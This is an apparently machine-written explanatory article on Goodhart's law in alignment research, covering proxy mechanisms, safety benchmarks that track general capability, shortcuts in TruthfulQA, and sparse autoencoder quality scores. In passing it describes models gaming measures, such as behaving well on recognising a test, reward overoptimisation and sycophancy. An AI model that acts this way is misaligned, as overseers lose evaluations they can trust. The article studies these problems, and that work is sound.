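# Goodhart's law in AI alignment research: when progress measures stop tracking safety

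## Proxies, milestones and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once people or systems optimise it. It comes from an economist's remark about monetary policy, and later writers have applied it to school examinations, citation counts and machine learning. The law matters to AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend without causing serious harm, because it affects how they can tell whether they are making progress.

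A research effort's target is the property it is meant to improve. One target might be that a model never helps anybody make a nerve agent; another might be that a system more capable than its overseers does not deceive them. Researchers can seldom measure such things directly. A serious harm may be so rare that months of ordinary use produce no instance of it, or it may depend on systems that nobody has built yet. Other targets are hard to observe even in current models. Researchers can read a model's stated reasons, for instance, but they cannot directly observe whether those are its real reasons. More generally, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) argue in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the function that would score how good an option truly is may take too long to compute, be hard to describe, or be unknown. Institutions count citations, for example, because nobody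 can write down a formula for being a good scientist.

Alignment researchers also use proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the target, such as a benchmark score, a refusal rate or a success rate on a staged test. A milestone is a stated result that funders or colleagues use to judge a project, usually a proxy reaching a given value by a given date. DARPA, the American defence research agency, builds milestones into its funding decisions through the *Heilmeier Catechism*, eight questions that it applies to every proposed research programme. George Heilmeier, the agency's director from 1975 to 1977, devised them. Applicants must state their objective without jargon, describe current practice and its limits, explain what is new, and say who would care, what the risks are, how much the work will cost and how long it will take. The last question is "What are the mid-term and final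 'exams' to check for success?"

Heilmeier's early work helped lay the foundation for liquid crystal displays, where passing the exam is nearly the same as reaching the target, since anyone can see whether the screen works. A programme to prevent deception by future AI systems has no such exam. Any final exam it sets will be a proxy, and the programme can pass it without preventing deception.

### Where the law comes from

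Charles Goodhart presented the idea in 1975, in a paper on British monetary management at a conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the proceedings the following year, and one of its bibliographies identifies the paper as the first to refer to what became the law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording: an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". For example, a central bank might notice that one measure of the money supply moves with inflation, start setting policy by it, and find that the relationship breaks down as banks and borrowers adjust.

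The social scientist Donald Campbell had independently reached a similar idea. He presented a version of his paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) in Hungary in May 1974, so Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, places Campbell before Goodhart. Under Campbell's law, which is about people, the more a quantitative indicator counts in social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the processes it should monitor.

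The best-known wording came two decades later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry on open scholarship, she was writing about examination performance. Her version is the easiest to remember and also the most sweeping, because it leaves out both Goodhart's statistical regularity and Campbell's corruption. (Her "target" is a value to aim for, which in the vocabulary used here is a milestone; "target" here always means the underlying property.)

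### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. In their simplest model, a "regulator" (whoever makes the choice) cannot see the goal and so accepts only options whose metric exceeds some threshold. They describe four ways this can go wrong.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a metric equals the goal plus a random error. Selecting for high scores then also selects for large errors, so the chosen options are on average worth less than they appear. This happens with every inexact metric. For example, if a funder ranks a hundred filters against harmful requests on a single set of 200 prompts and backs the winner, that filter's lead is due partly to merit and partly to luck in which prompts the set contained.

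In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low above the speed they were designed for, so the link between measured wind and damage changes at the speeds that matter most. In research, suppose that among explanations of ordinary length, longer ones describe a model's reasoning more faithfully. A laboratory that trains for length could then end up with fifty-page explanations in which the extra pages are padding. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in alignment, compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolating a curve beyond the data, and adds that the change is hard to anticipate because it is sharp.

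Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. If two quantities move together only because a common cause drives both, forcing one up does not raise the other. For example, careful engineering teams may write more automated checks and also build safer systems. A manager who orders every team to double its number of checks will get more checks, but the order won't make the teams more careful.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals, and it is the mechanism closest to Campbell's law. The standard example, whose historical accuracy is doubtful, is that the British in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. An equivalent in AI research would be a company that knows which published prompts an auditor will use and trains its model on them before the audit.

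The mechanisms often occur together, and a falling correlation alone does not show which of them is at work. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat the four categories as "candidate analogues, not diagnoses". In their view, an investigator needs evidence of the mechanism itself, such as the selection or the intervention, and not just a symptom, to name a category.

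### Picking the best of a hundred

The regressional case is simple enough to work in numbers. Suppose a funder compares 100 projects. Each has a true value V, its contribution to the target, and a measured score P = V + E, where E is an error. Let V and E be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2, and half of that variance comes from real value. Writing E[ ] with square brackets for an average, the expected value of a project that scores p is

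E[V | P = p] = p × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)) = p/2.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The scores here are spread √2 times as widely, so the winning project scores about 3.55 on average but is worth about 1.77.

That is still a good outcome. A funder choosing at random would get 0 on average, and one who could see V itself would get 2.51, so selecting on this rather poor proxy captures about 70 percent of what the second funder would get. But anyone who reports the score of 3.55 as the achievement overstates it twofold. The absolute gap between score and V also grows with the number of candidates, and software can now generate thousands of them. The best of ten scores 2.18 and has a V of 1.09, a gap of 1.09, while the gap for the best of a hundred is 1.77.

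The share of a score that reflects true value depends on the ratio of the two variances. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the correlation between measure and goal as ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the error variance divided by the goal variance. The share is ρ². In the example, ρ is about 0.71 and the share is one half. If the projects differ so little in true value that Var(V) is a tenth of Var(E), the share drops to one eleventh. Benchmarks on which the leading systems have similar scores may be close to this case. Ulurmak and Kurban report an analysis of sixty widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation, meaning little spread among the top systems, in 29. They also cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16 percent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without an estimate of the error, a reader cannot work out how far to discount a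 lead.

The correction is easy when the variances are known, so *Embedded Agency* ranks this as the easiest form of Goodhart to correct and says to "just use Bayes". The correction can reverse a ranking. With Var(V) = 1, a project that scores 3.0 on a test with error variance 3 has an expected value of 0.75, while one that scores 2.0 on a test with error variance 1/3 has an expected value of 1.5.

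### When the error has a heavy tail

Much of this comfort depends on the normal distribution, whose extremes thin out very fast. A distribution has a heavy tail when its extremes thin out more slowly than any exponential curve. Thomas and Kwa (2023) explain why the difference matters in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*. Of the normal draws that lie at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than one in a hundred reach five, so a very high score most likely combines a fair amount of value with a fair amount of error. When the components are heavy-tailed, a very high sum usually comes from one enormous component. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, that component is nearly always the error. Expected value then rises under mild selection, peaks, and falls back towards the average of the unselected population. With light-tailed error, harder selection continues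 to raise expected value.

A scoring bug gives the flavour. Take the funder's projects again, and let each have a 1 percent chance of a fault, such as a leaked answer key, that adds 10 points to its score and nothing to its value. Among 100 projects the chance of at least one fault is 63 percent, and a faulty project practically always wins. The expected worth of the winner drops from 1.77 to about 0.77. Among only ten projects it is about 0.99, so the larger search produces the worse winner. (A jump of fixed size is not a heavy tail in the strict sense, and a large enough search would recover, because many faulty projects would then compete with one another on merit.)

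El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that the correlation between measure and goal turns negative among the top candidates when the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a standard heavy-tailed distribution. By their rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, a correlation of 0.9 is enough to select roughly the top half of candidates but no smaller group, 0.99 is enough for the top 14 percent, and safely selecting the top 1 percent requires 0.99995. They also simulated a simple content recommender whose designers underestimate how quickly users become addicted. Measure and goal had a correlation of 0.8 over 100,000 candidate settings, but the setting that scored best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for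 the best available setting. They do not present the simulation as evidence about real systems, and its result depends on an error they put in by hand.

Most of these results assume that value and error are independent and add together, and that optimising means picking high scorers from a fixed population. Thomas and Kwa acknowledge that independence is the weak assumption. A commenter on their post objected that people usually worry about proxies that behave differently in different domains. An expert's opinion of a research proposal is good evidence until the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, and that failure is unlike independent noise. The mathematical results can also change when independence fails. Suppose value V is standard normal, and the error has variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is exactly zero otherwise. If the error were independent with variance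 4 throughout, the expected value would keep rising with the score. Here it levels off at 1 under extreme selection, even though the best projects are scored more accurately, because nearly all the top scorers are projects with V below 1 that a large error has lifted. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers, according to its subtitle, an "independence-free" formalisation.

### Models that optimise and communities that optimise

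Most of the technical literature concerns a model in training. Developers specify a reward, which is already a proxy for what they want, and an algorithm adjusts the model in many small steps to increase it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) showed that optimising a language model too far against a learned reward model lowers its performance on the true objective. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. With light tails, independent errors should not have caused this decline. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors were not independent, which supports the commenter's objection. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimising a general-purpose system becomes harmful,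 and that such optimisation therefore needs a principled limit.

A research community also optimises by hill-climbing, which means making repeated changes and keeping those that raise a score. Researchers tune a method until its score rises and publish the variants that did well, reviewers and funders favour high scores, and the next group starts from the best-scoring method. This process has far fewer steps than a training run and no explicit reward function. The people involved can notice that a measure has gone bad and replace it, but they have a conflict of interest because their careers depend on it. The formula P = V + E applies to both kinds of optimisation, but the experimental findings do not transfer as easily. A curve from reward-model training is little help in predicting how many rounds of publication a benchmark can go through before it stops being useful.

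### Three situations under one name

People use "Goodhart's law" for at least three situations that call for different evidence and different repairs.

Sometimes the measure never tracked the target. This is not strictly a Goodhart effect, because there was no relationship to collapse, and Manheim treats finding a metric close to the goal as a separate problem from what happens once people use it. It is a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. If every dishonest transcript in a test for lie detectors is longer than every honest one, a detector can score perfectly by counting words, even before anyone has optimised for the test. An investigator can find this flaw as soon as the test appears by checking the score against an independent measure of the target or against a rival explanation such as length. Optimising less would not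 fix the test, so it needs replacing.

In other cases the measure tracked the target until people selected on it. The early data look good, but the correlation weakens among the selected methods or in the new region that selection has reached. Regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart mostly fall into this group. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and the measure may still be useful for methods that researchers did not choose or tune using it.

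Another possibility is that a person, company or model gamed the measure. For example, a company might train on the audit prompts, or a model might behave well because it has recognised a test. Gaming is a response to being measured, so the investigator has to compare how the party behaves when it knows about the measure with how it behaves when it doesn't. This is difficult with a model, which may be able to tell the two situations apart.

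One measure can go through all three, and there is often too little data to tell them apart. Laboratories rarely keep scores from before a benchmark became popular, and without those scores, a measure that has become unreliable looks much like one that was never reliable.

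## Safety benchmarks that mostly measure general capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Models improve at almost every kind of written test as developers train them on more data with more computing power. A model's score on a safety benchmark made of written questions may therefore rise simply because the model has become better at answering questions. Developers publish safety benchmark scores with each new model, and readers tend to take a higher score as a sign of a safer model.

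In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often safety benchmarks mostly track general capability. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety gains. Researchers had mostly relied on verbal arguments to decide whether a property such as truthfulness was separate from capability, but Ren and colleagues thought equally convincing arguments could be made on both sides. They proposed settling each case by measuring the property's correlation with capability.

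### The capabilities correlation, step by step

The method starts from a table with one row per model and one column for each of twelve capability benchmarks, which cover common sense, logic, medicine, mathematics and general knowledge. One version covers 26 chat models, which developers have trained to follow instructions and hold conversations. Another covers 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text.

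Ren and colleagues then reduce each row to a single number. They rescale every column to mean 0 and variance 1 and use principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of columns that varies most across models. A model's value on this first principal component is its capabilities score. The component captured 70.8 percent of the variance among chat models and 78.3 percent among base models, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. Among chat models, the scores range from −7.56 for the smallest, Qwen1.5 0.5B, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

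Finally, they orient each safety benchmark so that higher means safer, and compute the Spearman correlation between the models' capabilities scores and their safety scores. This is the benchmark's capabilities correlation. It compares only rankings, so it is 1 if both scores rank the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed.

Here is a made-up example with five models, two capability tests and three safety tests.

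| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capabilities score | Ethics quiz | Fairness test | Resists flattering the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 30 | −1.41 | 50 | 74 | 90 |
| B | 45 | 40 | −0.35 | 58 | 81 | 79 |
| C | 50 | 10 | −1.06 | 61 | 70 | 84 |
| D | 55 | 50 | 0.71 | 70 | 66 | 55 |
| E | 65 | 70 | 2.12 | 82 | 77 | 62 |
| **Capabilities correlation** | | | | **0.90** | **0.10** | **−0.90** |

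With only two columns that are positively correlated, the first component weights them equally. Model A is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean in knowledge and 0.5 below in maths, so its capabilities score is (−1.5 − 0.5)/√2 = −1.41. The two tests correlate at 0.65, so the component captures (1 + 0.65)/2, or 82.5 percent, of the variance.

When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

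where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The ethics quiz and the capabilities score disagree only about the order of B and C. That makes Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. A company that replaced model B with model E could announce a 24-point gain in ethics without having done any work on ethics.

A capabilities score depends on which benchmarks go into it, so Ren and colleagues also correlated the safety scores with an estimate of the computing power used in training. The two methods gave mostly similar results. Among base models, training compute and the capabilities score correlated at 0.965.

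### Which benchmarks track capability

To judge what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues used the average correlation between capability benchmarks, 0.675, as a reference. They treat correlations below 0.40 as low. They report correlations as percentages, so their 82.2% for the ETHICS benchmark is 0.822 in the table below.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
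| QuALITY | Questions on long passages, used in research on supervising stronger models | 0.888 | 0.905 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.822 | 0.703 |
| ANLI | Logical inference on examples chosen to fool older models | 0.815 | 0.745 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 | 0.697 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation quality, as a proxy for human preference | 0.787 | 0.642 |
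| GPQA | Graduate-level science, also used in supervision research | 0.777 | 0.804 |
| Discrim-Eval | Unequal decisions across groups | 0.332 | 0.141 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 0.285 | −0.316 |
| Calibration error on MMLU | Whether stated confidence matches accuracy | 0.201 | 0.025 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Stereotyped guesses when the text gives no answer | −0.373 | 0.308 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −0.314 | −0.792 |
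| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.668 | −0.656 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.886 | −0.906 |

(The calibration row uses accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, in place of the capabilities score.)

"Safetywashing" found that around half of the safety benchmarks it tested correlated highly with general capability. Dan Hendrycks, the paper's senior author, also led the work on the ETHICS benchmark, so the criticism extends to the group's own benchmarks.

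Safety tests with similar names often differed widely in how they correlated with general capability. In the bias benchmark BBQ, some questions leave open which of two people did something, so the right answer is that the text doesn't say, while others state who did it. Scores on the ambiguous questions correlate with capability at −0.373, and scores on the disambiguated ones at 0.768, since answering those mostly requires reading the passage. BBQ includes the disambiguated questions only for comparison, but according to Ren and colleagues, developers such as Google DeepMind still report them as a safety metric. Robustness tests show a similar split. Older ones, which alter the wording of ordinary language tasks, track capability about as closely as the unaltered tasks do, but tests of whether a model can be talked into a harmful answer do not.

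Ren and colleagues conclude from these mismatches that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research, but their data do not support so broad a claim. They presented rival arguments for most of the fields they covered and showed that the arguments did not settle what the correlations would be, but they did not collect theorists' predictions in advance and check them against the results. A theorist could also reply that current benchmarks do not measure the property the theory is about, and Ren and colleagues themselves say something similar about alignment benchmarks.

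### How one formula mixes two properties

Calibration is the clearest case because the mixing can be derived. Suppose a model gives each of its answers a confidence c, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average of (c − y)², and lower is better. Let a(c) be the share of correct answers among those given with confidence c. Writing c − y as (c − a) + (a − y) and squaring, the cross term averages to zero, because y averages a within the group, and (a − y)² averages a(1 − a). So

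Brier score = E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)(1 − a(c))].

The first term is the squared calibration error, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The second term, refinement, goes to zero as the model approaches perfect accuracy, regardless of its calibration.

A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A stronger model that is right 95 percent of the time and always reports 80 percent confidence scores 0.0225 + 0.0475 = 0.07. The stronger model's score is much better (lower), although its stated confidence is off by 15 points.

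Real models show the same pattern. On MMLU, chat models' Brier scores had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while their RMS calibration errors had a correlation of only 0.201. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend the calibration error for comparing models, though they say the Brier score may still work for comparing calibration methods on a single model. The separation is less clear on PIQA, a common-sense test, where chat models' calibration errors had a correlation of 0.479 with accuracy, above the threshold Ren and colleagues set for a low correlation.

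Dropping the refinement term also discards information about which answers to check. Suppose two models are both right 75 percent of the time. The first assigns 75 percent confidence to every answer. The second assigns 100 percent to half its answers, all of which are right, and 50 percent to the rest, half of which are right. Both have a calibration error of zero, but only the second model's confidence scores show a user which answers to check. The refinement term is 0.1875 for the first model and 0.125 for the second. If calibration error became the milestone, a developer could meet it with a model that assigns its average accuracy as the confidence for every answer.

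### What a high correlation can mean

TruthfulQA is a good test of whether a high correlation with general capability makes a safety benchmark bad, because its creators have replied to that criticism. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) has 817 questions in 38 categories that test whether models repeat common misconceptions, which they may learn from human text. When the benchmark came out, the larger models of the time did worse on it because they were better at imitating the errors in their training data. Today the most capable models often score highest, so the correlation between capability and score has gone from negative to positive on the same questions.

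In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), two of whom co-wrote the original paper, argue that a good score requires both background knowledge and what they call a truthful orientation, a disposition to give the true answer over the popular one. If every laboratory trained its models to a similar level of truthful orientation, most of the remaining differences in their scores would come from knowledge. The benchmark would then correlate strongly with capability but still be sensitive to truthfulness.

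Suppose a benchmark score is S = K + T, where K is a model's knowledge, T is its truthful orientation, and the two are independent. The correlation between S and K is then √(Var(K) / (Var(K) + Var(T))). If knowledge and truthful orientation vary equally across models, the correlation is about 0.71. If laboratories' models then become more alike in truthful orientation, until Var(T) is a ninth of Var(K), it rises to 0.95, although a model that lost its truthful orientation would still lose just as many points. Even 0.71 is above the 0.675 that Ren and colleagues found among capability tests, so by their standard a benchmark that measures both properties equally could count as a capability test.

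There is some evidence that TruthfulQA measures more than general capability. Evans and colleagues report that base models score well below chat models of the same general capability. Something in the later training raises the score without a matching rise in capability. It is harder to tell from the scores alone whether the chat models are more truthful or just more cautious in their answers.

A benchmark can also correlate with capability because the safety property itself improves with capability. A model that makes fewer arithmetic mistakes will make fewer mistakes with drug doses, and a test of safe dosing ought to reflect that. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents of this kind, but they argue that safety researchers should work on problems that ordinary progress won't fix. They also suggest judging a new safety technique partly by how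 much it makes a safety property improve with scale. A technique that succeeded in this would raise the benchmark's capabilities correlation, so a high correlation could come from a solved problem as well as from a bad test.

Telling these apart takes an experiment that changes the safety property while holding capability fixed, such as training one model in two ways and checking whether the score tracks an independent measure of the property. Until someone does that, a high correlation between score and capability supports only the narrower conclusion that developers can reach a target score by building a larger model. Reaching such a milestone is therefore no evidence that a safety programme worked.

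### Low and negative correlations

Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation with general capability does not show that a benchmark is good. Random scores would also have a correlation near zero. HaluEval, one of the benchmarks they include, asks models to spot invented content in answers, and its question-answering part has a correlation of only 0.184 among chat models. But the invented answers tend to be longer than the genuine ones, so a rule that flags every answer of more than 27 characters classifies 93.3 percent of them correctly, compared with 62.6 percent for GPT-3.5.

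Negative correlations with capability need the same care. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber topics, and Ren and colleagues invert its accuracy so that ignorance counts as safety. The inverted score correlates with capability as strongly as QuALITY does, but negatively. This makes it useless for safetywashing, because a company cannot raise the score by training a bigger model. But a model too weak to answer any exam question would also pass, so differences in score between models are poor evidence of anyone's safety work. WMDP is mainly used to test unlearning, by comparing a single model before and after knowledge is removed from it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the general point that GPT-5 may be judged worse than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot.

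The correlation between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks depends on which models are tested. It is −0.792 among base models and −0.314 among chat models. Base models are not trained to refuse, so a weak one may score as safe because it fails to produce a usable harmful answer. Chat models can also score well by refusing, which weakens the correlation.

Sycophancy is the most worrying negative result, since it concerns a model's behavior more than its knowledge, and the correlation is nearly the same in both groups. Even here, part of the trend may come from small models that cannot infer the user's beliefs from the prompt and so cannot flatter them.

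All of these figures are also imprecise. Even with 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 0.40 would have a 95 percent interval of roughly 0 to 0.7, and these models are not independent, since eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen1.5. This imprecision does not undermine the large values in the table, but many of the differences among the low ones could be noise.

### TruthfulQA without the questions

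The multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA has a separate flaw that lets test-takers rule out wrong answers without knowing the subject. It pairs one correct answer with several wrong ones, and many of the wrong ones are paraphrases of each other. If two of the options for what a song is about are "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana", neither can be the only correct answer, so a test-taker can cross out both. Picking the odd one out also works well.

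In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout, calculated that a simple decision tree using such rules could reach 79.6 percent accuracy with the question hidden, compared with about 22 percent for random guessing. The 79.6 percent figure is theoretical and may be slightly too high. When Turner had a language model apply the rules, its accuracy was about two thirds.

Evans and colleagues responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer, matched in format and length where possible. They also checked whether models had been using the shortcut. They reasoned that if the extra options gave useful hints, capable models should do better with many options than with two. Nearly all the models did better with two, so the team thinks past results are probably valid.

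This check can only rule out heavy use of the shortcut. When a model doesn't know the answer, guessing between two options succeeds half the time, so a shortcut that worked 40 percent of the time would raise the multiple-choice score well above chance and still leave it below the two-option score. The original scoring method gives a better reason to think that the shortcut does not explain the 0.812 in *Safetywashing*. The evaluator obtains the model's probability for each answer separately and then compares them, so the model never sees the options side by side. Ren and colleagues left out closed models partly because such probabilities were hard to obtain, which suggests that they scored the test this way.

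The new version also contains hints to the right answers. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers in 790 question pairs, and the classifier picked out the true answers with 68.9 percent accuracy, where chance is 50. One reason is that the questions are about misconceptions, so a negative answer is often the right one. The classifier learned from labelled examples, which a model taking the test doesn't have, so the result shows that hints exist but not that models use them. The paper's project page offers a cleaned set of 476 pairs on which the surface features do little better than chance. The ranking of 14 open models stayed largely the same on the cleaned set, which fits the view of Evans and colleagues that the hints had not distorted comparisons much.

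*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models can often pick the right answer on popular multiple-choice benchmarks without seeing the question. It recommends asking for a free-form answer and having another model compare it with a reference answer. Several models changed rank significantly under this method.

### Newer models

The models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier and have openly available weights. Ren and colleagues also ran their capability tests on GPT-4o, which scored clearly higher than all of these models, but they did not recompute the safety correlations with it included. Two re-analyses from 2026 cover later models.

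In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Capability, measured with MMLU and GPQA, had a correlation of 0.60 with success on ordinary agent tasks, 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks, and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they enlarged the panel to about 40 models, the correlation became 0.34 for jailbreak resistance and −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks. These shifts are within the margin of error, and the tests differ from those in *Safetywashing*, so the results do not establish a trend. But they make it unwise to state as fact that more capable current models resist jailbreaks less.

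The same work shows how small samples can mislead. With seven models, scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, appeared to trade off against the ability to recognise harmless behaviour in records of agents' actions, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Wang and colleagues describe all their analyses as exploratory, and they ran each model only once per benchmark.

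They also found that R-Judge's scoring formula hides a difference, much as the Brier score does. In R-Judge, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Its score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets F1 = 2π/(1 + π). For R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested. F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly passed correlated at only 0.16, so whether R-Judge looks like a capability test depends on which measure is used.

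*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, across 53 open and closed models. It tested whether benchmarks said to measure the same concept rank models in the same order. For safety concepts, they often agreed only weakly. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, since tests of supposedly different abilities often agreed as closely as tests of the same ability. This fits the single dominant component reported in *Safetywashing*. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias measure in recent commercial model releases, but it correlated more closely with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks.

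When benchmarks agree only weakly, a developer who reports a score on one reveals little about how the model would score on the others. Weak agreement does not prove that any particular benchmark is bad. As Desai and colleagues point out, two tests of "bias" may define it differently and both be valid.

### What benchmark makers check, and what they could report

Many benchmark makers never test whether their scores mean what they claim. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks, selected from 46,114 papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The earlier figure on uncertainty estimates also comes from this review. About 78 percent of the articles defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The reviewers single out alignment benchmarks for targeting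 contested ideas such as harmlessness. Only 53.4 percent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2 percent compared their results with those of similar benchmarks. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

The review has two limits. When two reviewers coded the same article, they agreed only moderately (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and a benchmark can be valid even if its makers did not argue that it was. A separate review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which Ulurmak and Kurban summarise, also lists failures of construct validity among nine systemic problems, along with misaligned incentives and gaming.

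Bean and colleagues suggest that when a benchmark requires something it isn't meant to measure, such as world knowledge, its makers test that separately and adjust the score. Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their capabilities correlation, that designers look for safety properties that do not rise with capability, and that developers claim safety progress only when safety has improved by more than capability gains would produce. They doubt that asking people to compare methods on the same model is enough, because early work on image recognition introduced robustness metrics that controlled for general accuracy, and later researchers gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues would rather build the control into the benchmark, as calibration error does by leaving out the refinement term.

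But if funders began to reward low correlations with capability, people could game that measure too. If a benchmark correlates with capability at 0.80, adding random noise with three times the variance of the original scores lowers the correlation to 0.40, the edge of the low range, but only makes the benchmark worse. A designer therefore also has to show that the scores are repeatable and agree with another test of the same property. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found one such agreement, a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks in a separately built test. The estimate is based on 19 models and has a wide interval, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the result supports a claim about that behaviour, not about safety in general.

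## Quality scores for sparse autoencoders

Researchers also score the tools they use to look inside models. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. If developers could identify concepts from those numbers, they might detect a deceptive plan that never appears in the model's answers. One popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope each direction will represent one concept.

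The set has to be large because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Each concept has its own direction, called a feature, and only a few features are active at a time.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector z, most of whose entries are zero, and the decoder uses z to build an approximation x̂:

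z = f(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's direction. The function f sets most entries to zero. The SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), for example, have 73,728 latents for the 2,304-number activation vectors of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Between 80 and 320 latents are active (nonzero) at a time.

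In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the sum of the latents' absolute values, multiplied by a constant λ that sets the price of using them. Several later designs replace the penalty with a firmer limit. TopK keeps only the k largest latents for each input, BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs learn nested sets of latents, each of which has to reconstruct the input by itself.

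The loss has no term for meaning, and it can be lower for the wrong directions. Suppose a model has a feature for anger in direction (1, 0) and a feature for customers in direction (0, 1), and a letter of complaint activates both, so x = (1, 1). An SAE with a latent for each feature reconstructs x perfectly with a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a single latent for angry customers, in direction (1, 1)/√2, also reconstructs x perfectly, but that latent has the value √2, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. If the two features often occur together, training will tend to produce the combined latent, although the model has no such feature.

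### Proxies for unknown features

Nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses, so nobody can check an SAE against one. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote in March 2025 that it is unclear whether a true set of concepts even exists. Researchers therefore compare SAEs by proxies. The simplest is the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. They usually measure reconstruction by

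explained variance = 1 − E[‖x − x̂‖²] / E[‖x − E[x]‖²],

which is 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. Allowing more active latents raises it, so a new design counts as progress if it explains more variance with the same number of active latents.

Automated interpretability scores are meant to measure whether people can make sense of the latents. A language model reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a short description, such as "expressions about future deadlines". A second model uses only this description to predict which other passages will activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of those predictions, averaged over a random sample of latents.

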